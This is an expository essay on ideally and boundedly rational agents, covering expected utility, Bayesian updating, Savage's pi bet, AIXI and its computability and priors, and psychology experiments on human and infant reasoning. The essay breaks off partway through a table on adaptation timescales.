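# Ideal and Bounded Rational Agents: Can People Be Compared with Agents That Have Optimal Reasoning Built In?

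## What is an ideally rational agent, and what does it never have to learn?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Much of it concerns a hypothetical *ideal agent*, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly and who always chooses in line with those beliefs and its desires, without spending any time or effort. People are *bounded agents*, with limited time, memory and computing power. Unlike the ideal agent, they also have to learn how to reason.

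A student in a first statistics course reads about a disease that one person in a hundred has, and a test that detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease, she says about 90%. Her teacher then has her count. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. So only 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, or about 15%. The student had ignored the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is in the population. If she learns to take base rates into account, she will also be better at judging how far to trust burglar alarms and spam filters.

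An ideal agent given the same figures answers 15% the first time. It doesn't need the lesson, and the standard theory can't describe such an agent learning it.

### Preferences, expected utility and updating

The usual account of ideal choice goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Their agent compares *prospects*, which are lists of possible consequences with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a compact version of their axioms:

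- Ordering. The agent can rank any two prospects (ties count as a ranking), and the rankings never run in a circle: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom. If Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. This rules out consequences that are infinitely better or worse than others.
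- Independence. If P is at least as good as Q, then a 30% chance of P, with R otherwise, is at least as good as a 30% chance of Q, with R otherwise. The same holds for any other percentage. The part that two gambles share makes no difference to which is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that whenever an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a way to assign a number u(x), a *utility*, to each consequence x so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher *expected utility*:

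$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here p_i is the probability of consequence x_i. The formula is an average of utilities, with likelier consequences counting for more.

*Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives an example of why the average is over utilities and not over money. Someone with no savings can choose between a certain million dollars and an even chance of three million or nothing. The gamble is worth more on average, at $1.5 million, but the first million makes most of the difference to her life. If her utilities for nothing, one million and three million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500, the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble only 750, so she should take the million.

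The continuity axiom lets us derive these utilities from her preferences. We raise the chance of winning three million until she is indifferent between the gamble and the sure million. With the utilities above, this happens when the chance p is two in three, because 1,500p then equals 1,000. Her point of indifference fixes the utility of a million relative to the other two outcomes. The utilities therefore summarise her preferences, and she doesn't need to have thought of any numbers herself.

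The philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that expected utility theory concerns which acts an agent should choose and leaves open the mental process behind the choice. People often misread the theory as requiring constant calculation, but habits and plans can also maximise expected utility, often with less effort than arithmetic would take.

The axioms cover preferences at a single moment. Someone who prefers tea today and coffee tomorrow violates none of them. To describe an agent that takes in evidence, the theory needs a further rule about how beliefs change, and the usual one is *Bayesian updating*. When the agent observes evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is its old conditional probability of H given E, which Bayes' rule expresses as:

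$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. For the patient, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The bottom is the overall chance of a positive result, which is 0.009 for people with the disease plus 0.05 × 0.99 for people without it, or 0.0585. Dividing the two gives the teacher's 15%. If the patient also tests positive on a second test, whose errors are independent of the first's, the 15% becomes the new prior and the same rule raises the probability to about 77%.

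### Learning facts and learning to reason

Before it has seen anything at all, then, an ideal agent already has

- a space of hypotheses, covering every way the world might be that will ever bear on its choices;
- a prior over those hypotheses;
- a utility function;
- a rule of inference, which is Bayesian updating;
- a rule of choice, which is to maximise expected utility.

Together, the last two could be called the agent's *built-in rationality*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the ideal agent as a family of models, because decision theorists have not settled whether, for instance, some desires are irrational in themselves or an agent without evidence must treat certain possibilities as equally likely. Two ideal agents can also disagree with each other. Savage's axioms in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) yield personal probabilities as well as utilities, but he held that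 two reasonable people with the same evidence may still give a proposition different probabilities. He doubted that any further principles would remove the disagreement. His axioms exclude conflict within one person's own beliefs and preferences. Freedom from such conflict is called *coherence*.

An ideal agent can still learn. It may start out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings and end up knowing them in detail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of learning with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold in his mind every game it could possibly be, and he knows exactly what any sequence of button presses would do in each one. The only thing he doesn't know is which game he is playing. He may press a button just to find out, and the result rules out some of the games but never changes the way he thinks.

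The student, by contrast, learned a *reasoning skill* rather than a particular fact. She had the same information about the patient when she gave her first answer, including the base rate and the test's error rates. The lesson changed how she draws a conclusion from those figures, and that change will carry over to problems about entirely different subjects.

An ideal agent is certain of every mathematical truth from the beginning, so it can never learn that Bayes' theorem is true. We therefore can't fit her case to Alexei's by supposing that she learned the theorem as just another fact and updated on it.

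### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

An ideally rational agent spreads its probability over the states of the world that it regards as possible. Any statement that follows logically from what the agent knows is true in all of those states, so the agent is certain of it, however long its shortest proof is. An agent that knows every logical consequence of what it believes has *logical omniscience*, which most formal models of judgement and decision assume.

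Savage saw the difficulty in his own theory. His examples of things a person might be uncertain about include whether an egg is rotten, yesterday's temperature in Chicago and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He admitted that pi was an odd example, since a person could in principle find out anything about it by thinking hard enough. He concluded in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical statement, meaning one that can be proved or disproved.

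In 1967 he turned this into a problem about a bet. Suppose a person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi that she doesn't know. She would naturally give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10. These probabilities add up to one, and they are hard to fault as a guide to betting without a computer. But they violate the axioms, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. If it is a 7, then "it is a 7" is true in every possible state and must have probability 1, and the other nine possibilities must have probability 0. To comply with the axioms, she would have to work out the digit. If the prize is ten dollars and the calculation would take fifty dollars' worth of her time, she would be forty dollars worse off for doing it.

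Savage called some departures from the theory "laudable" for this reason. He asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, though he could not show it. The philosopher Hacking took up the question and stressed that it arises wherever one statement follows from others, not only in cases involving pi or gambling.

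*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The correct answer is "181 and 457". It follows from arithmetic you are already sure of, so the probability axioms require you to be sure of it too. The textbook also uses chess as an example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two ideal agents would know which of these is true, so either they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move.

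The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several attempts to account for people who do not know the digit. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the answer and reveals only part of it. She can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, because that is an ordinary fact about a person. But as the encyclopedia observes, this replaces her original uncertainty, which was about the digit, with a different one. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the ideal as the standard and introduced a measure of how far someone falls short of it. Their measure makes it possible to say that a person has become less incoherent, which the original axioms do not.

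Another proposal, from the statistician Peter Walley, is that an agent should treat as possible anything it has not yet found to be inconsistent with its information. The pi bettor would then treat all ten digits as possible until she does the calculation. I suspect most readers will find this closest to ordinary life. But what the agent regards as possible now depends on its procedure for detecting inconsistencies, and some procedures are better than others, so agents in the theory can again differ in how well they reason.

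### AIXI: everything to learn about the world, nothing about reasoning

Nobody has described an agent of Alexei's kind more fully than the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who introduced *AIXI* in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition and not a working program. It interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. This goes on until the last cycle of its life, m. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and it gives simpler environments more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight w to every possible history of AIXI's life. Let e_t stand for the observation and the reward that arrive together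 in cycle t, and let the subscript 1:m mean every cycle from the first to the last:

$$w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each q is a program, and so a hypothesis about the environment. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum picks out the programs that, when U runs them on AIXI's actions, produce a given sequence of observations and rewards. Each program has the weight 2 to the power of −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. In the second step AIXI uses these weights to choose its action:

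$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big)\, w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The large brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. It starts at the last cycle and works back to the present one, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action at each point.

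AIXI's formula also applies Bayes' rule, although it contains no fraction. Each deterministic program either reproduces AIXI's history so far or fails to, so new evidence either leaves the program's weight unchanged or removes it. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but it would not change which action is best. The formula represents environments that involve chance as mixtures of deterministic ones.

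Hutter compares AIXI with a young animal because it is "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch. A robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. But AIXI never has to learn how to choose its actions, because the same equation selects all of them from the start.

Hutter points out that deductive logic is not part of AIXI's design. He thinks it would be interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so earns reward, which nobody had shown when he wrote. In one sense, AIXI would then have learned to reason, since it might come to predict which proofs a mathematician will accept and act accordingly. But it would learn this as a regularity in its environment, by the same elimination of programs as before. Unlike the student, it would have no bad way of drawing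 conclusions to replace with a better one.

AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI also explores without being specifically told to, since an action that is likely to reduce its uncertainty can raise the reward it expects later.

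How well AIXI does depends heavily on its prior. In 2012 Hutter counted AIXI's complete definition among its merits, noting that ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves the prior open. Later work, some of it his own with Jan Leike, weakened that claim. The prior's measure of simplicity depends on which universal machine one uses to measure program length, and some choices are disastrous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI begins with a strong belief that the environment will give it zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed course of action. It may then never depart from that course, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the belief. Such an agent can do badly for its entire life even though its inference and choices are flawless given its prior, so built-in rules of reasoning don't protect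 it from a bad prior.

AIXI is also *incomputable*, meaning that no computer, however fast, could carry out its definition exactly. Its hypotheses are all computable, so it cannot have hypotheses about itself. The original AIXI can therefore learn nearly anything about the world outside it, but it cannot consider whether its own way of thinking is a good one. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI cannot consider itself as part of its environment, and they point to an extension by Meulemans and colleagues that addresses this.

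### Three uses for a theory, and Simon's proposal

No person resembles the ideal agent, but whether that counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *descriptive* theories, which explain or predict how people actually judge and decide, from *normative* theories, which set the standard for evaluating a judgement or decision. A *prescriptive* theory recommends what people should do, given both a standard and the facts about their abilities. For example, Giuseppe Peano's axioms are the normative standard for adding whole numbers, but they do not describe how a child thinks when she adds, and starting with them would not teach her to add. A good curriculum for children will differ from one for adults, even though the right answers are the same.

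The statistics student's case fits the same scheme. The claim that people often neglect base rates is descriptive, the claim that the answer is 15% is normative, and the choice between teaching her the formula and having her count people is prescriptive. crazy88 gives the example of the *sunk cost fallacy*, the habit of sticking with a project because of what one has already spent on it. The habit violates expected utility theory, psychologists document it, and some theorists prescribe basic training in microeconomics as a remedy.

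Unlike the encyclopedia, crazy88 defines normative decision theory as the study of what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose. By that definition, the pi bettor who sensibly declines to calculate falls short of the norm and can at most be excused. The encyclopedia's definition leaves open where the standard comes from, so she may be meeting a different and better norm.

In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. *Economic man* is the ideal agent of economics, who knows all of his options, foresees their consequences and can solve whatever optimisation problem they present. Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* for his alternative in 1957. The term now covers descriptive, normative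 and prescriptive work, including later attempts to define rationality by the best program a limited machine can run or by how well an agent learns to reason. Simon was partly objecting to the way Paul Samuelson and others had shifted economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose, leaving the mental process outside the theory. Simon thought that process was the main thing to explain. An economist who records only choices would see an unexplained change in how the student bets after her lesson.

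## Could optimal reasoning be built into a finite mind, and is any of it built into ours?

A bounded agent wouldn't need the statistics student's lesson if it had the right answers from the start. The most direct way to build them in is a table that lists the best response to every situation. Suppose an agent receives one of ten possible signals at each step and lives for 100 steps. Its best response at the last step may depend on every signal so far, so the table needs an entry for each of the $10^{100}$ possible sequences. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so even at one entry per atom, the table would fill about $10^{20}$ universes. An agent that could distinguish more than ten signals would need an even larger table.

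Somebody would also have to fill the table in. Whoever did so would have to work out the best response to every sequence, so the table only moves the reasoning from the agent to its designer. (Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies, raises the further question of whether such an agent would be intelligent.)

Real minds store rules instead of tables. A child who can do long multiplication doesn't need to memorise the product of every pair of numbers. But applying a rule takes time, and for some of the ideal agent's tasks, the time required is as unattainable as the memory a table would need.

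### Checking beliefs and computing probabilities

An ideal agent's beliefs never contradict one another. One way to check for contradictions is with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the statements the beliefs involve. Each new independent statement doubles the number of rows, so 138 statements need $2^{138}$ rows, or about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this example in a 1986 book. He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and found that it would not finish in twenty billion years, then the estimated age of the universe.

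The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats the example with 140 beliefs but describes the rows as pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, and a patient person could check them all. But checking pairs isn't enough to show that the whole set is consistent. For example, any two of "the dinner is on Monday or Tuesday", "it isn't on Monday" and "it isn't on Tuesday" can be true together, but all three can't.

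Truth tables are slow, but modern programs settle many consistency problems with thousands of statements in seconds. Still, nobody has found a method that is quick for every set of beliefs, and most computer scientists think there is none.

Reasoning with probabilities is difficult in the same way. A *Bayesian network* stores probabilities compactly in a diagram where each variable, such as a disease or a symptom, has probabilities that depend only on the few variables that point to it. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, but if each depends on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to fix the probability of every combination. A finite mind could easily hold such a network. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that getting exact answers from Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, meaning that a quick method that worked for every network would also provide quick methods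 for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is one of those problems. A network can represent it by treating each basic statement as a separate fair coin toss and adding a variable that is true when all the beliefs are true and false otherwise. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so an agent that could always compute that probability could always check consistency.

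Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty in general. An agent can estimate how common a disease is by simulating the network a few thousand times and counting. But to estimate how likely a particular patient is to have it, the agent must discard every simulation that does not match the patient's findings. With thirty findings that each occur half the time, independently of one another, only about one simulation in a billion matches. Cleverer methods do not avoid the problem in general either. An agent can always get within one half of a conditional probability by answering "50%", but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any fixed margin smaller than that is also NP-hard.

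These proofs concern the worst case. Exact inference is easy in many networks, including those without loops in which each variable depends on only a few others. A mind might have exact inference built in for such networks, but it would then reason optimally only when it faced problems of that kind.

### What it costs to imitate AIXI

No computer can run AIXI exactly, and in general more computing time doesn't let a program approach it the way one can approach pi by computing more digits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not generally *limit computable*, which would mean that some program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had. One obstacle is ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either will do, but there may be no finite calculation that can establish that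 the values are equal and not just very close. The other obstacle arises for an AIXI with an infinite future, because the usual definition of its expected reward depends on its surviving forever. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by changing the definition of expected reward and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. That version is limit computable, though there is still no way to tell when its answer has become reliable.

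Hutter had proposed a computable substitute much earlier, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, the agent, now usually called *AIXItl*, runs every program up to l bits long for up to t units of time and takes the action of the program with the best rating. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so a cycle takes about $2^l \times t$. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each program runs for a billionth of a second, AIXItl takes about 40 trillion years to choose one action when it runs the programs one after another.

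Before it starts, AIXItl also has to find out which programs it can trust, because each program rates itself. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the computation this takes grows as $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$, where $l_P$ is the length of the longest proof that AIXItl will consider. AIXItl then does at least as well as any program within its limits that comes with a short enough proof that it never overrates itself, but it ignores even excellent programs that have no such proof.

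Nearly all of this computing time goes to searching for a program. The program that AIXItl ends up following needs only time t per cycle, so a creature born with that program would do as well in a tiny fraction of the time, though something else would have had to find the program first.

### Rules of inference without a good prior

It would also need a suitable prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) introduces the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI perform badly for its whole life. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior is built around any fixed course of action that a computer could follow, however foolish. A "hell" environment behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while AIXI keeps to that course, but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments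 a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that it is in hell.

While AIXI obeys, hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence ever shifts the 99%. If AIXI departs from the course, it can hope for reward only in the remaining 1% of cases:

$$V(\text{depart}) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

AIXI follows the prescribed course as long as it expects more than a small reward, ε, from doing so. Otherwise it may deviate, because it has little to lose.

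Another of their priors makes an AIXI with a finite lifetime indifferent between all courses of action, because under that prior what it observes during its life doesn't depend on what it does. They also proved that for any way of behaving, including ones that any observer would call stupid, there is a prior under which a finite-lived AIXI must behave that way.

A bad choice of universal machine does much less harm to an agent that only predicts. If a computer program generates the sequence of symbols being predicted, changing the universal machine changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee because it also acts, and it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that adding a drive to explore can ease the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only "natural" universal machines, meaning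 those that a short program on some reference machine can imitate, but which machines count as natural then depends on the choice of reference machine.

A finite mind can't avoid this by making no assumptions. *The roots of rationality*, a recent interdisciplinary survey by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, lists the "no free lunch" theorems among its principles of rationality. According to these theorems, no learning procedure is best in every environment, and any assumption a procedure relies on will mislead it in some environment. Good built-in reasoning therefore has to suit a particular kind of world.

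### An agent that is smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. She may well know a short description of it, such as the laws of physics, but she would still lack the room to work out everything that follows from that description.

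Emmy can't hold even one of the complete hypotheses that Bayesian updating needs. Every model she can hold is false in some detail, but many of the theorems that guarantee good results for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's models is true.

Emmy's decisions are also part of her world, which can make their expected utility impossible to calculate. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself so well that she is certain she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero. To calculate the expected utility of taking the five, she would have to divide by that probability, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Alexei doesn't have this problem because he has no model of himself. People take the ten without any such calculation, and Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone can yet explain in general terms how people do this.

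Cherniak (1981) says in *Minimal Rationality* that every human is in the "finitary predicament" of having limited time and cognitive capacity, and that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would be in it. If only an ideally rational creature could have beliefs, nobody would have any. But a creature that drew no conclusions at all couldn't have beliefs either. Imagine someone who supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she is standing below the dam and would like to live. If she never puts these together, and never draws conclusions in any other case, then calling them her beliefs explains nothing she does. Cherniak therefore describes a *minimal* agent, which makes some of the useful inferences and misses others.

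An agent needs some way to select which inferences to make. It can't always do this by reasoning, because that reasoning would also require selecting inferences, and so on without end. Cherniak thinks unconscious mechanisms do most of the selecting, and that these may come from learning or natural selection. On his account, then, a finite mind must have some rationality that it didn't acquire by reasoning, though far less than the ideal agent has.

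### Movement, cake and ping-pong balls

Several psychologists have gone further and argued that people come close to the ideal on some tasks. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested this with arm movements in 2004. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but the apparatus shifted it sideways by an amount that varied between reaches. The shift averaged 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through each reach, the cursor either flashed as a sharp dot, flashed as a blur, or did not appear.

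The average shift plays the part of a base rate, and the flash is the evidence about this particular reach. If s is the shift that the person sees and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that glimpse in centimetres, the Bayesian estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sigma^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times s}{\sigma^2 + 0.5^2}$$

Suppose the cursor seems to be 2 cm off, and the average shift is 1 cm. If the glimpse of the cursor is as uncertain as the shifts themselves (both have σ = 0.5 cm), the best estimate is halfway between the two, at 1.5 cm. If blur doubles the glimpse's σ, the best estimate drops to 1.2 cm. After about a thousand practice reaches, people corrected their movements in this way, relying more on the average when the glimpse was blurrier.

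Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) asked some 350 students to make everyday predictions, such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, how much a film will earn given its takings so far, and how long a cake will stay in the oven given the minutes it has been there. Each student answered one version of a question, and the researchers compared the median answer for each starting value with the best Bayesian prediction from real records. The best way to predict depends on the quantity. Life spans cluster around an average, so the predictions for an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old should be nearly the same. Film takings have no typical size, so the best guess multiplies the takings so far by a roughly constant factor. The students' median answers followed the right pattern in most cases. For the reigns of pharaohs, the pattern was right but the numbers were too high, perhaps because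 the students knew something about kings but little about ancient Egypt.

The students' median answers were nearly optimal, but it's doubtful that most of the individual students were. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that the same medians would appear if each student remembered only two examples, such as two films or two cakes, and guessed from those. The spread of individual answers fitted this account better than the idea that each student knew the whole distribution.

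Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia (2008) tested 8-month-old infants, who had never been taught statistics. An experimenter closed her eyes and drew five ping-pong balls from a covered box, then uncovered the box. Infants looked longer when the draw was unlikely given the contents, for example when four white balls and one red had come from a box of mostly red ones. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. When the experimenter took the balls from her pocket instead, the difference in looking time disappeared, so the infants weren't just reacting to a mismatch of colours. If nine balls in ten were red, drawing four red and one white would be 729 times as likely as drawing one red and four white. The infants had some sense of which draw was more likely, but that requires much less than computing a probability.

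These experiments also don't show that optimal inference is present at birth. Eight-month-old infants have already had time to learn, and Körding and Wolpert's volunteers learned the average shift in the laboratory. The way the volunteers combined that average with the evidence might be innate, since nobody taught them how to do it.

### Tuned processes and rational people

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018), by contrast, reviewed eight ways in which perceptual decisions depart from the optimum. When one answer is more likely in advance, for instance, people shift towards it, but often by too little. They also trade speed against accuracy badly, give the wrong weights to different senses and report more or less confidence than their accuracy warrants. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build models that explain both its errors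 and its successes.

Optimality is also hard to test, because researchers choose a Bayesian model's prior, the reliability of the evidence and how much each kind of error matters. With enough freedom, they can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) called the results "just-so stories". For example, in the *size–weight illusion*, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. If people expect small things to be light and blend expectation with evidence, as the reaching volunteers did, the smaller object should feel lighter, so researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams published a Bayesian model that produces the illusion, using different assumptions about the densities people expect the objects to have. Their model may be correct, but Bayesians would not have counted the opposite result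 as evidence against their view either.

Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models were for and had named no better framework. The reaching and prediction experiments are less open to the charge than most. Körding and Wolpert chose the distribution themselves, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum took theirs from records, so neither pair could adjust the prior after seeing the behaviour.

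Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that even if these models are right, they don't show people to be rational in the philosopher's sense. Early Bayesian models applied Bayes' rule directly, but exact inference is usually too hard, so later ones assume the brain takes shortcuts. Levy's main example is a model in which people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough, noisy mental simulation of the physics. The model's designers estimate that people run between three and seven such simulations, whereas a physicist would run thousands.

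How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. Suppose a tower has a 70% chance of falling and each simulation accurately reflects that chance. Someone who knew the probability would always guess "fall" and be right 70% of the time. Someone who goes with the result of one simulation is right 58% of the time, and someone who takes the majority result of five is right about 63% of the time. Five simulations therefore provide a good part of the benefit of knowing the probability when the goal is to choose an action. But a single simulation is a terrible basis for beliefs, because its result suggests that the tower is certain to fall or certain to stand.

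Shortcuts also lead to recognised fallacies. In an experiment Levy describes, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes judge a tower more likely to collapse *and* drop its red blocks in front of the blue ones than to collapse at all. These judgements are incoherent, because the tower collapses in every case where both things happen. Defenders of the simulation model answered that people simulate only part of the scene to save effort. Levy accepts that this may explain the error but points out that it is still an error.

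Levy considers the answer that the mind is at least *approximately* Bayesian. In physics and engineering, a method counts as an approximation if it gets as close to the right answer as one likes given enough time, or if somebody knowingly chose it as an easier substitute. A brain that stops after five simulations usually meets neither condition. Others answer that people make good use of limited resources. Levy says this changes the question from whether beliefs fit the evidence to whether thinking is worth the effort. He would keep the ideal standard for beliefs, above all in science.

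Bhui and colleagues distinguish three things that people call rational: sound reasoning behind a decision, consistency among choices, and behaviour that helps an organism to survive and reproduce. The reaching experiment is evidence of a well-tuned process, which is closest to the third, but it is poor evidence of sound reasoning. The statistics student could have weighed the average shift correctly when reaching, then gone to class and ignored the base rate of the disease. Whatever her motor system does, she could not use it on a word problem. This is consistent with Bhui and colleagues' report that people's errors are generally larger when an experimenter describes a problem once in words, and smaller when people can practise and see the results.

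### Cohen's case that basic reasoning can't be faulty

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of her language, and *performance*, what she says on a given occasion, when she may be tired or distracted. A slip of the tongue is an error of performance and doesn't show that she has the wrong grammar.

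Cohen then argued that the standards of good reasoning come only from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, organized into a consistent system. Psychologists who describe people's reasoning competence start from the same intuitions and organize them too. He concluded that their description must agree with the standards, so human competence cannot fall short of them. On his view, when an experiment seems to find irrationality, either something interfered with performance, the subjects lacked some education, or the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

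He applied this to base rates. In one of his examples, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates B. By Bayes' rule the chance of B is only 4 in 23, or about 17%, but Cohen held that the patient should take the treatment for B because she cares about her own case and not about the long run. This is hard to accept even if every patient cares only about her own case. Among 100 such patients, 95 have A and 5 have B, and the test will indicate B for 19 of the first group and 4 of the second. If all 23 follow Cohen's advice, 19 will get the wrong treatment.

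The best-known reply came before the article, in 1980, when Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people accept the *gambler's fallacy*, the idea that a run of reds makes black more likely at roulette, even when someone states it as a general principle. These people's intuitions about cases agree with their general rule. If such agreement were enough to justify a rule, the gambler's fallacy would be justified.

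A defender of Cohen can answer that these people haven't reflected enough and would give up the fallacy after a good explanation. No doubt many would, but the statistics student also changed her mind after an explanation. If competence includes everything a person would accept after enough teaching, she was already competent before the lesson, and the term no longer distinguishes the reasoning she had from the reasoning she could acquire.

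The two sides disagree in a similar way about experiments on the *selection task*. People see four cards with a letter or a number showing, and have to say which ones they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is the vowel and the odd number, and most people miss the odd number. Stich notes that people do just as badly with envelopes instead of cards, but substantially better when the rule connects things in a more realistic way. In a version that Richard Griggs and James Cox published in 1982, the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and about three quarters of the students solved it. Cohen's side can say that people had the logic all along and that abstract wording hampered them, but it is at least as plausible that the students knew how to catch under-age drinkers. If people can use general rules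 of logic only on familiar subjects, it is hard to tell those rules apart from knowledge of the subjects.

### Consistent choices at seven, eleven and twenty-one

If the ideal agent's rule of choice were innate, young children should choose as consistently as adults. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry tested this in 2001 with children aged about 7 and 11 and university students aged about 21. Each person made eleven choices between combinations of juice and bags of chips, and received one of the combinations they chose.

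The researchers looked for choices that no stable set of preferences could produce. Suppose a child could have either of two combinations and takes the first. Later she takes the second, although this time she could have had the first plus another bag of chips. If she prefers more to less, she has ranked each combination above the other. About a quarter of the 7-year-olds never contradicted themselves in this way, compared with over 60% of the 11-year-olds. University students did barely better than the 11-year-olds. Even the youngest children made far fewer contradictory choices than someone choosing at random would have.

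Children are somewhat consistent by the age of seven and become much more so over the next four years, but about a third of adults never become fully consistent, even when choosing snacks. We can't tell from the experiment what causes the improvement, because children's brains mature between 7 and 11, but children also spend those years at school and get a lot of practice at choosing snacks. Consistency is also a modest achievement, since a child who always takes as many chips as she can is perfectly consistent.

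### Adaptation from a single decision to evolution

We can more easily work out what is built in by asking when and by what process it was built. Bhui and colleagues describe six processes that can fit behaviour to the world over very different lengths of time.

| Process | An example of its timescale | One way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3.05 seconds for the fastest solution of a Rubik's Cube | The person misjudges what causes what |
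| Learning | 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice for a chess master | Feedback is late, incomplete or misleading |
| Development | Over 20 years for cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own attention and actions | Conditions change after the sensitive period |
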